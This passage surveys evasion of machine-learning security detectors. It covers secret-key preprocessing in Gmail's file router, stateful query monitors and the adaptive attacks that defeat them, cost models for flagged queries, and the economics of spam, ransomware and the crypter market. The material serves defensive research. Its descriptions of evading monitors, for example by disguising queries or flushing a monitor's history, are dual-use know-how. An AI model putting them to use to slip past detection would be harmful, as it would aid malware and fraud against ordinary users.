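For their final design, Nasr and colleagues made the hidden preprocessing far harder to guess. Before the model reads a file's 1,536 bytes, the system divides them into 96 blocks of 16 bytes and scrambles each block with a secret key and one round of AES, a standard encryption method. The model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled files. An AES key has at least 2¹²⁸ possible values, so attackers can't cover them as they did with the segment positions.

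Full AES has at least ten rounds, after which changing one bit of a block changes the whole block unpredictably. That would leave the model with little to learn from. One standard round spreads a changed byte over only four of the block's 16 bytes, so much of the file's structure survives. In the experiments, one round had little effect on accuracy, but further rounds reduced it considerably. The scrambling added less than a microsecond per file.

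The researchers tested this design against an attacker who trained 512 substitutes, each with its own key, and searched for changes that misled all of them. With 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. Some of those successes may not be due to transfer from the substitutes, since changing enough bytes can mislead the model even if the changes are random. Google has since deployed the design in Gmail.

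The difference between the two main results, 90% with 13 bytes and 20% with 50, should not be attributed to the key alone, because the first attacker had the deployed model and the second had only substitutes. Someone who obtained the new model and its key could still mislead it. An attacker who can query the deployed model directly also does better than one who relies on transfer.

One reason is that the key stays the same from file to file, so the model answers consistently and an attacker can use each answer to choose the next query. A new random transformation for every query would make the answers less reliable, but attackers can often average out the noise, as Athalye and colleagues did with randomised image defences.

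Nasr and colleagues say that their defence makes attacks harder but does not solve the problem. They wanted to ensure that the router was no longer the easiest part of Gmail's defences to defeat. They claim only that having the public model gives an attacker no advantage against the secret one, and acknowledge that attacks built on unrelated models might still transfer to it.

Carlini and colleagues would allow a defender to keep a secret that is small and easy to replace. The key comes close to meeting this standard, but the model was trained on files scrambled with one particular key, so replacing the key would mean training a new model.

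### Watching for similar queries

Secrecy offers less protection if attackers can keep querying the real system. A typical query attack submits thousands of slightly different versions of one item. Each query may look ordinary on its own, but it is unusual to receive so many similar ones. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, used this pattern to protect image classifiers that companies offer as online services.

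Their monitor keeps a record of each account's recent queries. A neural network E turns every picture into a list of 256 numbers, with similar lists for pictures that look alike. For each new query q, the monitor calculates the average distance to the k most similar earlier queries,

d(q) = (1/k) Σ ‖E(q) − E(qᵢ)‖,

and the service closes the account if d(q) is too small. Chen and colleagues used 50 earlier queries and set the limit so that the monitor would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

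One existing attack needed about 14,700 queries to produce a single evasive picture and triggered 288 detections. An attacker who lost an account at each detection would need nearly 300 accounts for that picture.

An adaptive attacker can disguise the queries, for example by changing each picture's brightness, and hope that the classifier's answers still apply to the undisguised picture. Chen and colleagues call this query blinding. Their most effective version, which used a neural network trained to produce the disguises, succeeded 76% of the time, using 13,400 queries and triggering 97 detections on average.

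They then estimated what the monitor would cost an attacker. Google's image service charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries at the time, so the attack would cost about $20 without monitoring. Suppose that the monitor stores each account's last 10,000 queries and the attacker wants to keep a single account. Just before each detection, the attacker can send 10,000 unrelated pictures to push the earlier queries out of the record. Avoiding all 97 detections takes

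97 × 10,000 = 970,000 queries,

which would cost about $1,500.

The estimate favours the attacker by assuming that they know when a detection is about to happen, but it also favours the defender, because 97 new accounts might cost much less than $1,500. It is now mainly of historical interest because it depends on 2019 prices and on attacks that were inefficient by later standards.

The monitor also can't detect transfer attacks, because these don't involve a series of queries. Chen and colleagues suggested combining it with a form of adversarial training designed to resist such attacks.

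### Attacks that adapt to monitoring

Opening new accounts was less effective against later monitors. Blacklight, published in 2022, compares queries from all accounts and rejects those that are too similar. It clears its record of queries about once a day, and its designers estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete the fastest attack.

But each time the monitor rejects a query, the attacker learns something about what it counts as too similar. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, developed attacks that use this information to space queries just far enough apart to avoid rejection. If the monitor still rejects a query, the attack replaces it with another. More widely spaced queries show less precisely how the classifier behaves, so the attack may need more of them.

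The adapted attacks often needed few extra queries. One attack on a classifier of small images needed about 900 queries without a monitor. Blacklight reduced its success rate to 0%, but the adapted version succeeded 99% of the time with about 1,500 queries. Feng and colleagues tested four monitoring defences, including the one from 2019. On every dataset they used, at least one attack succeeded at least 99% of the time.

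One of the four defences protected a malware detector that arranges a program's bytes in a grid and classifies the grid much like an image. Adapting one attack raised its success rate against the defended detector from 0% to 100%, with fewer than 1,000 queries on average. However, the defence was already weak, since another attack had succeeded 91% of the time without adaptation. The attacks changed the grid directly, so the results apply to the feature space and not to working malware.

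Feng and colleagues estimated that, at typical prices of $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, monitoring added only about $1 to $18 to the cost of an evasive item. They defeated the 2019 monitor without their new method, using more efficient attacks that had appeared by then and needed 2 to 21 accounts on average. The attacks that needed only two or three accounts just had to produce some wrong answer, which is easier than the task Chen and colleagues had set. But even attacks that had to produce a particular wrong answer, as in 2019, needed only 18 to 21 accounts.

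Making the monitor stricter didn't help much. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's similarity limit, its false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When they combined Blacklight with another monitor, the best attack still succeeded 95% of the time.

A monitor could hide its rejections by returning random answers instead. An attacker might still recognise these by analysing how the answers vary. A detector that answers suspicious queries at random will also sometimes pass malware that the attacker hasn't altered.

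Papers on newer monitors report better results. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports that its monitor detected six adapted attacks within three queries on average and reduced their success rate to 0%. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that no adapted attack succeeded within 50,000 queries, but it doesn't rule out success with more. In both cases the designers tested their own defence. Tramèr and colleagues broke many defences that had passed such tests, so these results need independent confirmation.

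### Why a flagged query costs more

The cost estimates above count every query equally, which makes sense for a paid image service but not for most security systems. An attacker loses almost nothing when a mail provider or social network lets a test item through, but if it flags the item, it may also restrict the account, block the attacker's network address or ask a person to investigate.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore split the cost of an attack into two parts:

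cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the detector flags, c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the additional cost of a flagged one. They used Facebook's published rules to estimate how far apart the two costs might be. A user could upload up to 1,000 photos to one album, but seven violations of the content rules led to a one-day restriction. From this and similar rules at Twitter, they estimated that a flagged query costs an attacker 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as one that passes.

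Ordinary query attacks are badly suited to such a system because they search for the boundary between what the detector flags and what it passes by submitting items on both sides of it. In tests of five attacks on an image classifier, the classifier flagged between 50% and 84% of the queries.

Suppose an attacker has one picture that the detector flags and another that it passes, and wants to find where the decision changes as one is blended into the other in 1,000 steps. A binary search, which tests the middle of the remaining range each time, needs only about ten queries, but the detector flags about half of them. The attacker can instead start at the picture that passes and move one step at a time until the detector flags a blend. That may take up to 1,000 queries, but only one gets flagged. A compromise is to take large steps until one is flagged, then small steps within that last interval.

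| Search method | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | About 10 | About 5 |
| Large steps, then small ones | Up to about 63 | Up to 2 |
| One small step at a time | Up to 1,000 | 1 |

The paper's title refers to a version of this problem, a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Debenedetti and colleagues changed the searches inside existing attacks and reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. But for attacks that limit the overall size of the change to a picture, the versions with the fewest flagged queries made 350 to 1,420 times as many harmless-looking ones.

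The trade-off was much better in a test on a commercial detector of sexual images. The ordinary attack made 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. The modified attack made 311 queries, of which it flagged 79. The modified attack is cheaper if

311c₀ + 79c_flagged < 225c₀ + 172c_flagged,

which simplifies to c_flagged > 0.92c₀. It therefore pays off even if being flagged only doubles the cost of a query. If attackers had to replace an account after every seven flagged queries, the ordinary attack would use up 25 accounts and the modified one 12.

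*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) describes a more recent method that minimises the total penalty for any ratio between the two penalties, and reports that it outperforms these earlier attacks. Even the improved attacks may attract too much attention. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender.

Monitoring for similar queries could make the careful searches less attractive, because a search that moves in small steps submits long runs of nearly identical items. Spacing the queries further apart would make them harder to link, but it would also make the search less precise and might lead to more flags. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't test their attacks against this kind of monitoring.

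### Testing offline

An attacker can avoid these problems by using a transfer attack. They test on their own computer, where the defender can't see the failed attempts, and send only the finished item to the real detector. Transfer attacks succeed less often than good query attacks, but an attacker may not need a high success rate.

If each submission has an independent chance p of success, an attacker needs 1/p submissions on average, and the detector catches 1/p − 1 of them. At the 35% success rate against the retrained copy of Magika, the attacker would need about 2.9 submissions, with 1.9 failures. At the 20% rate against the final design, the attacker would need five submissions, with four failures. Both failure counts are far lower than the 79 flagged queries in the test on the commercial image detector.

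The comparison is rough, because the systems differ and a file that fails once may well fail again after slight changes. In Gmail, misleading the router also doesn't guarantee delivery. Still, the comparison shows why a defence that stops most transfer attacks may not deter an attacker who has many files to send and loses little when one fails.

Attackers still need something to test against. If they train a substitute by querying the real detector for labels, they again risk having queries flagged, because some of the training items must be malicious. They can avoid this by using public data or a public model, as with Magika. They can also install a security product on their own machine, or pay a counter-antivirus service to test malware against many products without telling the products' makers. None of these methods gives them a copy of Gmail's new router, which runs on Google's servers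 with a secret key.

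## When evading a detector pays

Disguising an item takes time or money, so an attacker has to decide whether the extra victims are worth it. That depends partly on the detector and partly on what happens after an item gets past it, such as how many recipients open a file and how many victims pay.

### The attacker's profit

Suppose an attacker sends N items, the detector passes a share q of them, and a share r of the passed items succeed. If each success is worth V, the campaign costs F to set up and each item costs c to send, the attacker's profit is

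N q r V − F − N c.

A disguise that costs P raises the share passed from q₀ to q₁. If nothing else changes, the disguise is worth buying when

N (q₁ − q₀) r V > P.

Suppose an attacker sends out 10,000 copies of malware, and one in every 1,000 that get past the detector succeeds. If the copies are undisguised, 20% get through, or 2,000, and two succeed. The attacker then pays $25 for a crypter, which is software or a service that disguises malware so that antivirus products miss it. Now 80% get through, or 8,000, and eight succeed. The crypter adds six successes for $25, so it pays for itself if each is worth more than about $4.17.

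Now suppose the defender improves the detector until it passes only half of the disguised items. The crypter then adds three successes instead of six and breaks even at $8.33 per success. The improvement reduces the total from eight victims to five, but an attacker who makes $100 from each success will still buy the crypter.

A disguise also stops working once antivirus companies have seen it and updated their products. The table assumes that the share passed then falls back to 20%.

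| Deliveries before the disguise stops working | Added successes | Break-even value of a success |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 | $4.17 |
| 5,000 | 3 | $8.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | $41.67 |
| 100 | 0.06 | $416.67 |

If the attacker makes 1,000 deliveries a day and the disguise lasts one day, each added success has to be worth $41.67 for the attacker to break even. Buying a new disguise every day for ten days restores all six added successes but costs $250, which is still $41.67 each. An attacker who can send all 10,000 items before the detector is updated breaks even at $4.17 per added success. Fast updates therefore work best against attackers who have to spread their deliveries out.

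The disguise may also make an item less effective. If only one in 2,000 disguised items that pass the detector succeeds, the crypter adds two successes and breaks even at $12.50. At one in 4,000 it adds none, so it isn't worth buying at any price. Lowd and Meek give the example of a credit card thief who avoids certain purchases and is harder to detect as a result, but makes less money.

### What spam earned

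It is hard to measure r and V from outside a criminal business. In 2008, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured them for spam in *Spamalytics* by infiltrating a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sent the messages. Over 26 days, almost 350 million messages led to 28 sales and revenue of about $100 a day, according to SitePoint's *Spam ROI*. That is one sale per 12.5 million messages, with revenue of about $93 per sale, or $7.40 per million messages. The sale rate includes messages that filters blocked, so it corresponds to q times r in the formula.

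The researchers were observing only about 1.5% of the botnet's messages, and estimates of the whole operation's revenue differ. SitePoint gives $7,000 a day and $2 million a year, although $7,000 a day would come to about $2.6 million over a full year. *value of spam* (2008), a blog post about the study, gives $3.5 million a year. Kanich and colleagues thought the profit margin might be so thin that spammers had to run their campaigns carefully.

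Even with so few sales, a $25 disguise could quickly recover its cost. If it raised the share of this spam that passed filters from 20% to 80%, revenue would rise by about $22 per million messages. The campaign would recover the $25 after about 1.1 million messages, as many as it sent in two hours.

But a spammer with a thin margin is also vulnerable to better filtering. Halving the share of messages that get past filters would cut revenue to about $3.70 per million sent, and the campaign would lose money if sending a million cost more than that. It is hard to say how close most spammers were to this point. Three years later, *Show Me the Money* (Kanich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) still described knowledge of the number and value of orders from spam as "poor at best".

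### What ransomware and stolen passwords earn

Ransomware pays much more. IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* reports figures from the security consultancy S-RM, based on more than 800 incidents of all kinds in 2025. Of the ransomware victims, 24% paid, and the average payment was $296,000. Multiplying the two gives about $71,000 per victim, including those who paid nothing.

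Coveware, which helps ransomware victims, reports a lower payment rate and a much higher average payment. In the second quarter of 2026, 19% of its clients paid, and the average payment was $1,880,612, according to ASCII.jp's *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026), an interview with one of its specialists. That comes to about $357,000 per victim, including those who didn't pay. The median payment was only $150,000. The average was much higher because a few large law firms paid enormous sums to a group called Silent Ransom, which had stolen confidential legal records. Some of that money may have nothing to do with evading malware detectors. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) warns that several groups are tricking senior partners at law firms by phone and email, without any sophisticated hacking.

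Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that ransomware groups took $820 million in 2025, with a median payment of $59,556, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. Chainalysis found that the share of victims who paid fell from 63% in 2024 to 29% in 2025, while S-RM found that it rose from 14% to 24%. The two companies observe different groups of victims, so it remains uncertain whether the overall share is rising or falling.

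All of these amounts are far more than $4.17, but an infection is only the start of a ransomware attack. If one infection in 100 leads to an attack worth $71,000, an infection is worth $710 on average, and the six added infections in the earlier example bring in about $4,260 for a $25 disguise. Much of this isn't profit, because the attackers still have to explore the network, copy or encrypt data and negotiate, but the price of the disguise would hardly affect whether they use it.

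Criminals also buy access to victims' networks from initial access brokers, who break in and sell the entry. Chainalysis traced $14 million in payments to these brokers in 2025, about 1.7% of the ransomware revenue it traced. Some ransomware groups break in themselves, however, and some of the brokers' customers may have had aims other than ransomware.

Stolen passwords can be worth a lot too. In business email compromise, criminals misuse or imitate a company's email account to redirect payments. IDM reports that the average loss in S-RM's cases was $165,000, and that phishing for passwords accounted for 80% of the confirmed ways in. A typical stolen password is probably worth far less, because S-RM sees only serious cases.

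These figures show that a success can be valuable, but not how many deliveries each success took. *Spamalytics* is unusual because it counted both deliveries and successes.

Some attackers accept a very high fixed cost. In 2021 the CL0P gang used an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, to steal data from more than 100 organisations. According to Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026), the exploit reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware estimates that close to 25% of the victims paid and that CL0P probably earned tens of millions. One or two average payments would have covered the exploit's price. The same calculation, with a large F spread over many victims, applies to evading a learned detector, although CL0P wasn't doing that.

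### Evasion as a game

So far the detector has stayed the same while the attacker decides what to buy, but game models let the defender respond. In the game Dalvi and colleagues introduced, the spammer gains 20 points if a spam message passes and loses one point for each word added, so adding up to 20 words is worthwhile. The filter loses one point for passing a spam message and 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate one.

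They tested the game on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. With the 10-point penalty, an ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages when the spammer changed nothing and all 481 when the spammer added words. They then built a filter that expects the spammer's best move. To judge a message x′, it calculates

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that the spammer would turn into x′.

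This filter treats a message as suspicious if it barely passes because of a few harmless words, since many spam messages could most easily be disguised that way. It missed only 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones, while the ordinary filter blocked two legitimate messages. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, it missed more spam, 164 messages, compared with 408 for the ordinary filter.

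The recovery depends on the filter knowing the spammer's costs and the spammer not knowing that the filter has changed. An adaptive attacker would know about the change. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, with the spammer modelling the latest filter each time. In the word-adding version, the two sides kept changing their strategies. Words that looked harmless in one round became suspicious once spammers had used them, then looked harmless again after spammers dropped them.

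Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton investigate in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning* whether such a contest can reach an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* that in many security games the only equilibrium requires players to choose at random between strategies, which would justify randomising a defence. They study a game in which the attacker's gain isn't simply the defender's loss. That is closer to real crime, since a ransomware victim can lose far more than the attacker earns.

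An attacker who doesn't know the filter must also spend effort finding a message that evades it. Lowd and Meek define the minimal adversarial cost as the lowest cost a(x) among messages the filter passes. They measured how close an attacker could get to this minimum by sending test messages to two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, counting each added or disguised word as one unit of cost. More than half of the successful searches came within 17% of the minimum, and none ended more than 50% above it. Depending on the filter and the word list, the median search needed 9,000 to 261,000 test messages and found a message with 10 to 34 changes. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attacker never found a starting point for the search.

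A longer search can find a message that evades the filter with fewer changes. Against one of the filters, an attacker who tried 23,000 dictionary words needed a median of 261,000 queries and 23 changes. With only the 1,000 most common words, the attacker needed 25,000 queries but 34 changes. The longer search makes sense for someone who will send the message millions of times, because the attacker runs the queries only once, whereas the extra changes weaken every copy. Both filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail, so evading a filter with a more realistic threshold would probably take fewer changes.

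Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, add a penalty for failure. Suppose that disguising an item costs O, that the attacker gains G if the detector passes it and loses L if the detector flags it, and that a is the attack success rate. Attacking beats doing nothing when

aG − (1 − a)L − O > 0, or a > (O + L) / (G + L).

In the crypter example, if a success is worth $100, each item that passes the detector is worth 10 cents on average, and disguising an item costs a quarter of a cent. If flagged items cost the attacker nothing, the attack is profitable when more than 2.5% of items pass. If each flagged item also costs 10 cents, perhaps because the attacker has to replace accounts, more than 51% must pass. Samsinger and colleagues expect the penalty to be negligible in practice because most such crimes go unpunished, and they conclude that rational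 attackers will attack even when they have little chance of success.

They suggest that defenders could raise the attacker's costs, increase the penalties or reduce the reward. Victims who refuse to pay reduce the reward without any change to a detector. In the Chainalysis figures, ransomware revenue fell by 8% in 2025 while the number of victims rose by 50%, so revenue per victim fell by about 39%. Backups help some victims refuse, but IDM reports that 30% of the victims in S-RM's data who had fully working backups still paid.

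### Relying on features that cost money to change

A detector can also make evasion more expensive by relying on features that are costly to change. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, tried this with malicious links on Twitter. Spammers there send clicks through a chain of redirects to a landing page with the harmful content. The researchers rated the cost of lowering and raising each of 25 features, including these five:

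| Feature | Cost to lower | Cost to raise |
|---|---|---|
| Hashtags | Negligible | Low |
| Tweets from the account | Negligible | Medium |
| Different domains in the redirect chain | Low | Negligible |
| Geographic distance covered by the chain | High | Negligible |
| Network addresses per landing page | Low | High |

The distance between servers in a chain is hard to reduce because spammers often use hijacked machines scattered around the world, while benign chains usually stay within one or two countries. To imitate a benign chain, a spammer would have to buy servers close together. Putting each landing page on more addresses is also expensive, because the pages usually need bulletproof hosting from companies that tolerate criminal customers. Cheaper hosts would take the pages down more often and interrupt the business. Other changes, such as sending far more tweets than ordinary users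 do, cost no money but attract attention.

A monotone detector assumes that attackers can move each feature in only one direction. Chen and colleagues instead allow both directions and give every feature xⱼ a range,

[xⱼ − lⱼ, xⱼ + hⱼ],

where lⱼ and hⱼ are how far the attacker can lower and raise it. Cheap changes get a wide range and expensive ones a narrow range. In one version, with every feature scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the attacker could move a feature by 0.12 in a direction with negligible cost, 0.06 at low cost, 0.03 at medium cost and not at all at high cost.

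The detector consists of decision trees. For each test in a tree, ordinary training picks the feature and cut-off that best separate malicious items from benign ones. For each possible cut-off, the new method finds the training items close enough for an attacker to move across it, and assigns each one to whichever side makes the separation worse. It then picks the cut-off that separates the items best after this reassignment. In the paper's example of six items, an ordinary cut-off classifies all six correctly with no attack, but only four if the attacker moves items across it. A more robust cut-off classifies five correctly in both cases.

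Chen and colleagues tested the finished detectors with a white-box attack that finds the exact lowest-cost set of features that evades detection, so a weak search can't make the defence look better than it is. The table compares an ordinarily trained detector, two cost-aware detectors and one trained with an older robust method that allows every feature the same range of change. The rise in attack cost is calculated with the same weights for all four.

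| Training | Accuracy | False positive rate | Rise in attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | n/a |
| Same range for every feature | 96.59% | 5.49% | 8 times |
| Cost-aware, strongest result | 96.54% | 4.09% | 10.6 times |
| Cost-aware, fewer false alarms | 97.82% | 2.65% | 10.4 times |

Training that accounted for which features are expensive for attackers to change gave more protection than training with uniform ranges, and caused fewer false alarms. But its false positive rate of 2.65% was still about three times the rate with ordinary training, or about 1,880 false alarms instead of 630 among the 71,070 benign test items. Allowing for a stronger attacker didn't always help. One detector trained with much wider ranges raised the attack cost by a factor of only 3.4 and had a false positive rate of 9.62%.

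The costs in the table are relative weights that the researchers chose, so a tenfold rise doesn't mean a spammer pays ten times as much money. The attack also changed only feature values, not real accounts or servers. If the price of a disguise did rise tenfold, from $25 to $250, the break-even value in the earlier example would rise from $4.17 to $41.67. That might stop a spammer with a thin margin but would hardly matter to a ransomware group.

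### When hardening pays for the defender

The defender also has to decide whether robustness is worth its price. Samsinger and colleagues calculate the share of items that a model classifies correctly when a fraction ρ of all items are evasive:

(1 − ρ) × ordinary accuracy + ρ × accuracy under attack.

If A is the accuracy that a hardened model loses on ordinary items and B the accuracy it gains on evasive ones, the undefended model does better when

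ρ < A / (A + B).

Samsinger and colleagues' main example uses published results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the undefended model did better as long as fewer than about 17% of the pictures were adversarial. With results from another paper, the undefended model was best below about 10%, a lightly hardened model was best between 10% and 30%, and a more strongly hardened one was best above that. Samsinger and colleagues think the real share of items that attackers control may be as low as 1%, in which case a defender might rationally leave the model undefended even though attackers always attack.

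The 17% can't serve as a rule for malware or phishing, because it comes from image classifiers and treats every mistake as equally costly. Suppose instead that a missed evasive item costs M and a false alarm costs C. If hardening catches an additional share m of evasive items and raises the false positive rate by f, and has no other effects, it pays when

ρmM > (1 − ρ)fC.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 malicious files at the earlier company are evasive, and that hardening catches 80 more of them but raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. Across the company's 999,000 benign files, that adds 3,996 false alarms, or about 50 for each additional catch. If each alarm takes $10 of staff time to check, hardening pays when a missed file costs the company more than about $500. Only 0.01% of the files are evasive, far below 17%, yet hardening could easily be worthwhile if one of them might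 be ransomware.

For spam, a false alarm can be worse than a miss. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that blocking a legitimate message was 10 to 1,000 times as bad as letting a spam message through. Under that assumption, 50 false alarms for each additional catch would be far too many.

An adversarially trained model takes more computation to train than an ordinary model of the same design, but about the same amount to run. Randomised smoothing takes far more computation to run. With the thousand or so copies of each file that Huang and colleagues used, the company would have to run about a billion classifications to scan its million files.

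The person who chooses the detector may also bear only part of the loss when it fails. The owner of a hijacked computer in a botnet pays for its electricity and internet connection, as EmailCloud's *2005* points out, but may not notice. The owner therefore has little reason to pay for better protection, even though the computer sends spam to thousands of other people. Meanwhile, the spammer pays less per message.

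A mail provider can face a similar problem. Suppose that hardening its filter costs it $500 in complaints about lost mail for each additional phishing message stopped, and that a missed message costs the recipient $5,000 on average but the provider only $250. The provider would keep its old filter because hardening would lose it $250 per message, even though it would save the provider and recipient a combined $4,750. The provider would decide differently if it were liable for more of the loss, or if defrauded customers left. But those customers may never learn that a better filter would have stopped the fraud, though they can usually see when a filter has blocked a message they wanted.

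## The market for undetected malware

The $25 crypter price in the earlier break-even example is realistic. In a September advisory, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) gives US$25 as the starting price for disguising one file automatically, while complex or rapid work costs thousands. Crypter sellers offer customer support and compete on price, and other criminal businesses check whether the disguises work.

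### Who does what

To infect a computer, a criminal needs malware, a way to deliver it and usually a disguise. De la Cruz Alvarado and Pastrana Portillo (2024) explain in *Understanding Crypter-as-a-Service in a popular underground marketplace* that different suppliers sell each of these. A malware author might sell a program that steals passwords. A crypter seller then disguises the program, and a counter-antivirus service checks whether antivirus products still flag it. Finally, a distributor, such as a botnet operator, charges for installing it on victims' machines.

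Crypter sellers divide the work further. Developers write and update the crypter, salespeople advertise it and answer customers, and others collect payments and launder the money. One person may do all of this, but some sellers on HackForums, the English-language hacking forum in the study, said they were only reselling somebody else's product, an arrangement that helps the developer stay anonymous.

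Malware authors often hire others to disguise their programs because they would otherwise have to keep redoing the work themselves. Krebs on Security (2023) found that a forum user in 2009 was looking for someone to disguise software "every day, sometimes even a couple of times a day". The sellers of RedLine, a widely used program for stealing data, recommended a crypter (a disguising service) called Cryptor to their customers, and customers of Vidar, a similar program, got the same advice. Such partnerships are often a form of marketing that brings the crypter seller kickbacks and a better reputation, according to Recorded Future's *Malware Crypting Services and the Threat Actors Who Sell Them*, a survey of 24 sellers up to May 2026.

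### Why customers subscribe

A crypter is a kind of packer with two parts. The builder is the program the customer uses to encrypt the malware, and the stub is the short routine that decrypts and runs it on the victim's computer. The stub has to stay unencrypted because the computer couldn't run it otherwise. Once an antivirus company recognises a stub, its product can flag every file that carries it, whatever is inside. The seller then has to produce a new stub, and the customers have to encrypt their malware again. Many customers therefore pay for a period of access that includes these updates.

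The more customers use a stub, the sooner an antivirus company is likely to come across it. Sellers therefore charge extra for a private stub. One seller in Recorded Future's survey, under the name ImComplexed, charges $2,500 a month for a stub shared by up to five customers and $6,000 for a private one. The seller promises to replace a recognised stub within 24 to 48 hours on the shared plan and within 24 hours on the private one.

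Suppose antivirus companies take ten days to recognise a stub with one user and two days to recognise one with five. On the shared plan, the disguise works for two days and then fails for about a day and a half, so it works for about 17 days a month. On the private plan, it works for ten days and fails for one, so it works for about 27 days a month. The ten extra days cost $3,500, or roughly $350 each. A criminal who spreads malware all the time might pay that, but one who sends a single large batch after each update would gain little from the extra days.

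If the companies recognised stubs twice as fast, the shared plan would fall to 12 working days and the private plan to 25. Faster recognition therefore hurts customers of the cheaper plan more. The seller takes in $12,500 a month from five customers sharing a stub, about twice the price of a private one, but in this example has to replace the shared stub about three times as often.

### Thirteen years of sales on HackForums

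In April 2023, De la Cruz Alvarado and Pastrana Portillo collected 1,492 posts spanning 13 years from the crypter section of HackForums, along with 128,384 comments. About a quarter of the posts were requests, such as for help or a product to buy, and most of the rest were advertisements. Sellers offered free trials and round-the-clock support, and often added a disclaimer forbidding illegal use.

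Activity in this section of HackForums grew quickly after it opened in 2009 but dropped in 2011, the year a hacker group leaked the details of nearly 200,000 of the forum's users. Of the 100 most-viewed posts, only 15 had been active since 2020.

Thirteen of those 15 listed a price, ranging from $20 for disguising one file to $550 for a year's access. A month with a shared stub typically cost between $25 and $125, while one seller charged $210 a month for a private stub. De la Cruz Alvarado and Pastrana Portillo write that private stubs always cost more than shared ones, sometimes ten times as much. The listings support this only loosely, since one seller charged $60 for a month with a shared stub and $175 for 180 days with a private one, making the private stub cheaper per month.

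Several sellers also offered lifetime access, for $60 to $500. A lifetime licence is useful only while the seller keeps replacing the stub. Lifetime access to a crypter called Dataprotector, for example, cost $300, but posts in its thread stopped in 2020. That November, Romanian police arrested two people on suspicion of running Dataprotector and another crypter on the list, CyberSeal. According to the announcement in *Romanian Duo Arrested For Running Malware Encryption Service To Bypass Antivirus Software* (Dissent, 2020), more than 1,560 criminals had bought the two services. The pair also allegedly ran a scanning service where customers could test the crypters' output.

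CyberScoop reported that the two crypters sold for $40 to $300 and that the scheme had lasted a decade. If each customer paid once, sales totalled between $62,000 and $468,000. Renewals would raise that figure, but it still looks small beside the ransomware payments described earlier.

### What happens to an outdated disguise

De la Cruz Alvarado and Pastrana Portillo also tested ByteCrypter, one of the most popular crypters on the forum. Antivirus companies had already learned to recognise the version they used, which dated from June 2022. They disguised a cryptocurrency miner, which uses a computer's processing power to earn money, and the ordinary Windows calculator. They uploaded the original and disguised files to VirusTotal and counted how many antivirus engines flagged each one.

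| Program | Original flagged by | Disguised version flagged by |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency miner | 22 of 68 engines (32%) | 36 of 66 engines (55%) |
| Windows calculator | None | 54 of 71 engines (76%) |

The outdated disguise was worse than none, because it got the miner past only three engines and caused many more to start flagging it. Some engines also flagged the disguised calculator, which is harmless, so they were evidently reacting to the disguise.

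The disguised calculator set off more engines than the disguised miner, which surprised the researchers. Two files are too few to explain why. The miner is also a borderline case, because people can install mining software for legitimate reasons, which may be why most engines did not flag the undisguised version.

A customer who stops receiving updates can therefore end up worse off than one who never bought a crypter. The experiment doesn't show how quickly this happens, because the researchers didn't test the 2022 version when it was new. They also didn't test the latest version, which its seller claimed was still undetected.

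If antivirus companies flagged every encrypted or compressed program, they would cause false alarms on software that customers want to run. Game companies and other legitimate software makers use similar techniques to shrink their files and make them harder to copy.

### Prices since the HackForums study

The sellers in Recorded Future's survey charged from about $30 for one file to $20,000 for a premium package, which included two stubs at a time, customised help and a replacement within four hours of any detection.

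Prices per file can be much lower for customers who buy in bulk. A service called VIP Crypt charges $500 a week and says it re-encrypts the customer's file every ten minutes, which makes 1,008 versions a week at about 50 cents each. A seller that disguises Android apps charges $1,150 a month for 40 files a day, or 96 cents per file.

At these prices, recognising one exact file does little good. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that by the time a security company has found a disguised file and shared the details, the criminals may already have disguised the malware again. Companies then have to share more detections, and each is useful for less time. A detector that recognises the stub can do better, because many new versions may contain the same stub.

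Established sellers' prices have been fairly stable. The table compares a price list in Intel 471's *A Briefing on Malware Crypting Services* (2024) with Recorded Future's survey. Intel 471 prints the ASMCrypt price as "$3,0000", presumably a misprint for $3,000.

| Seller or service | Intel 471, September 2024 | Recorded Future, up to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VIP Crypt | $500 a week | $500 a week |
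| ASMCrypt | $3,000 a month | $3,000 a month |
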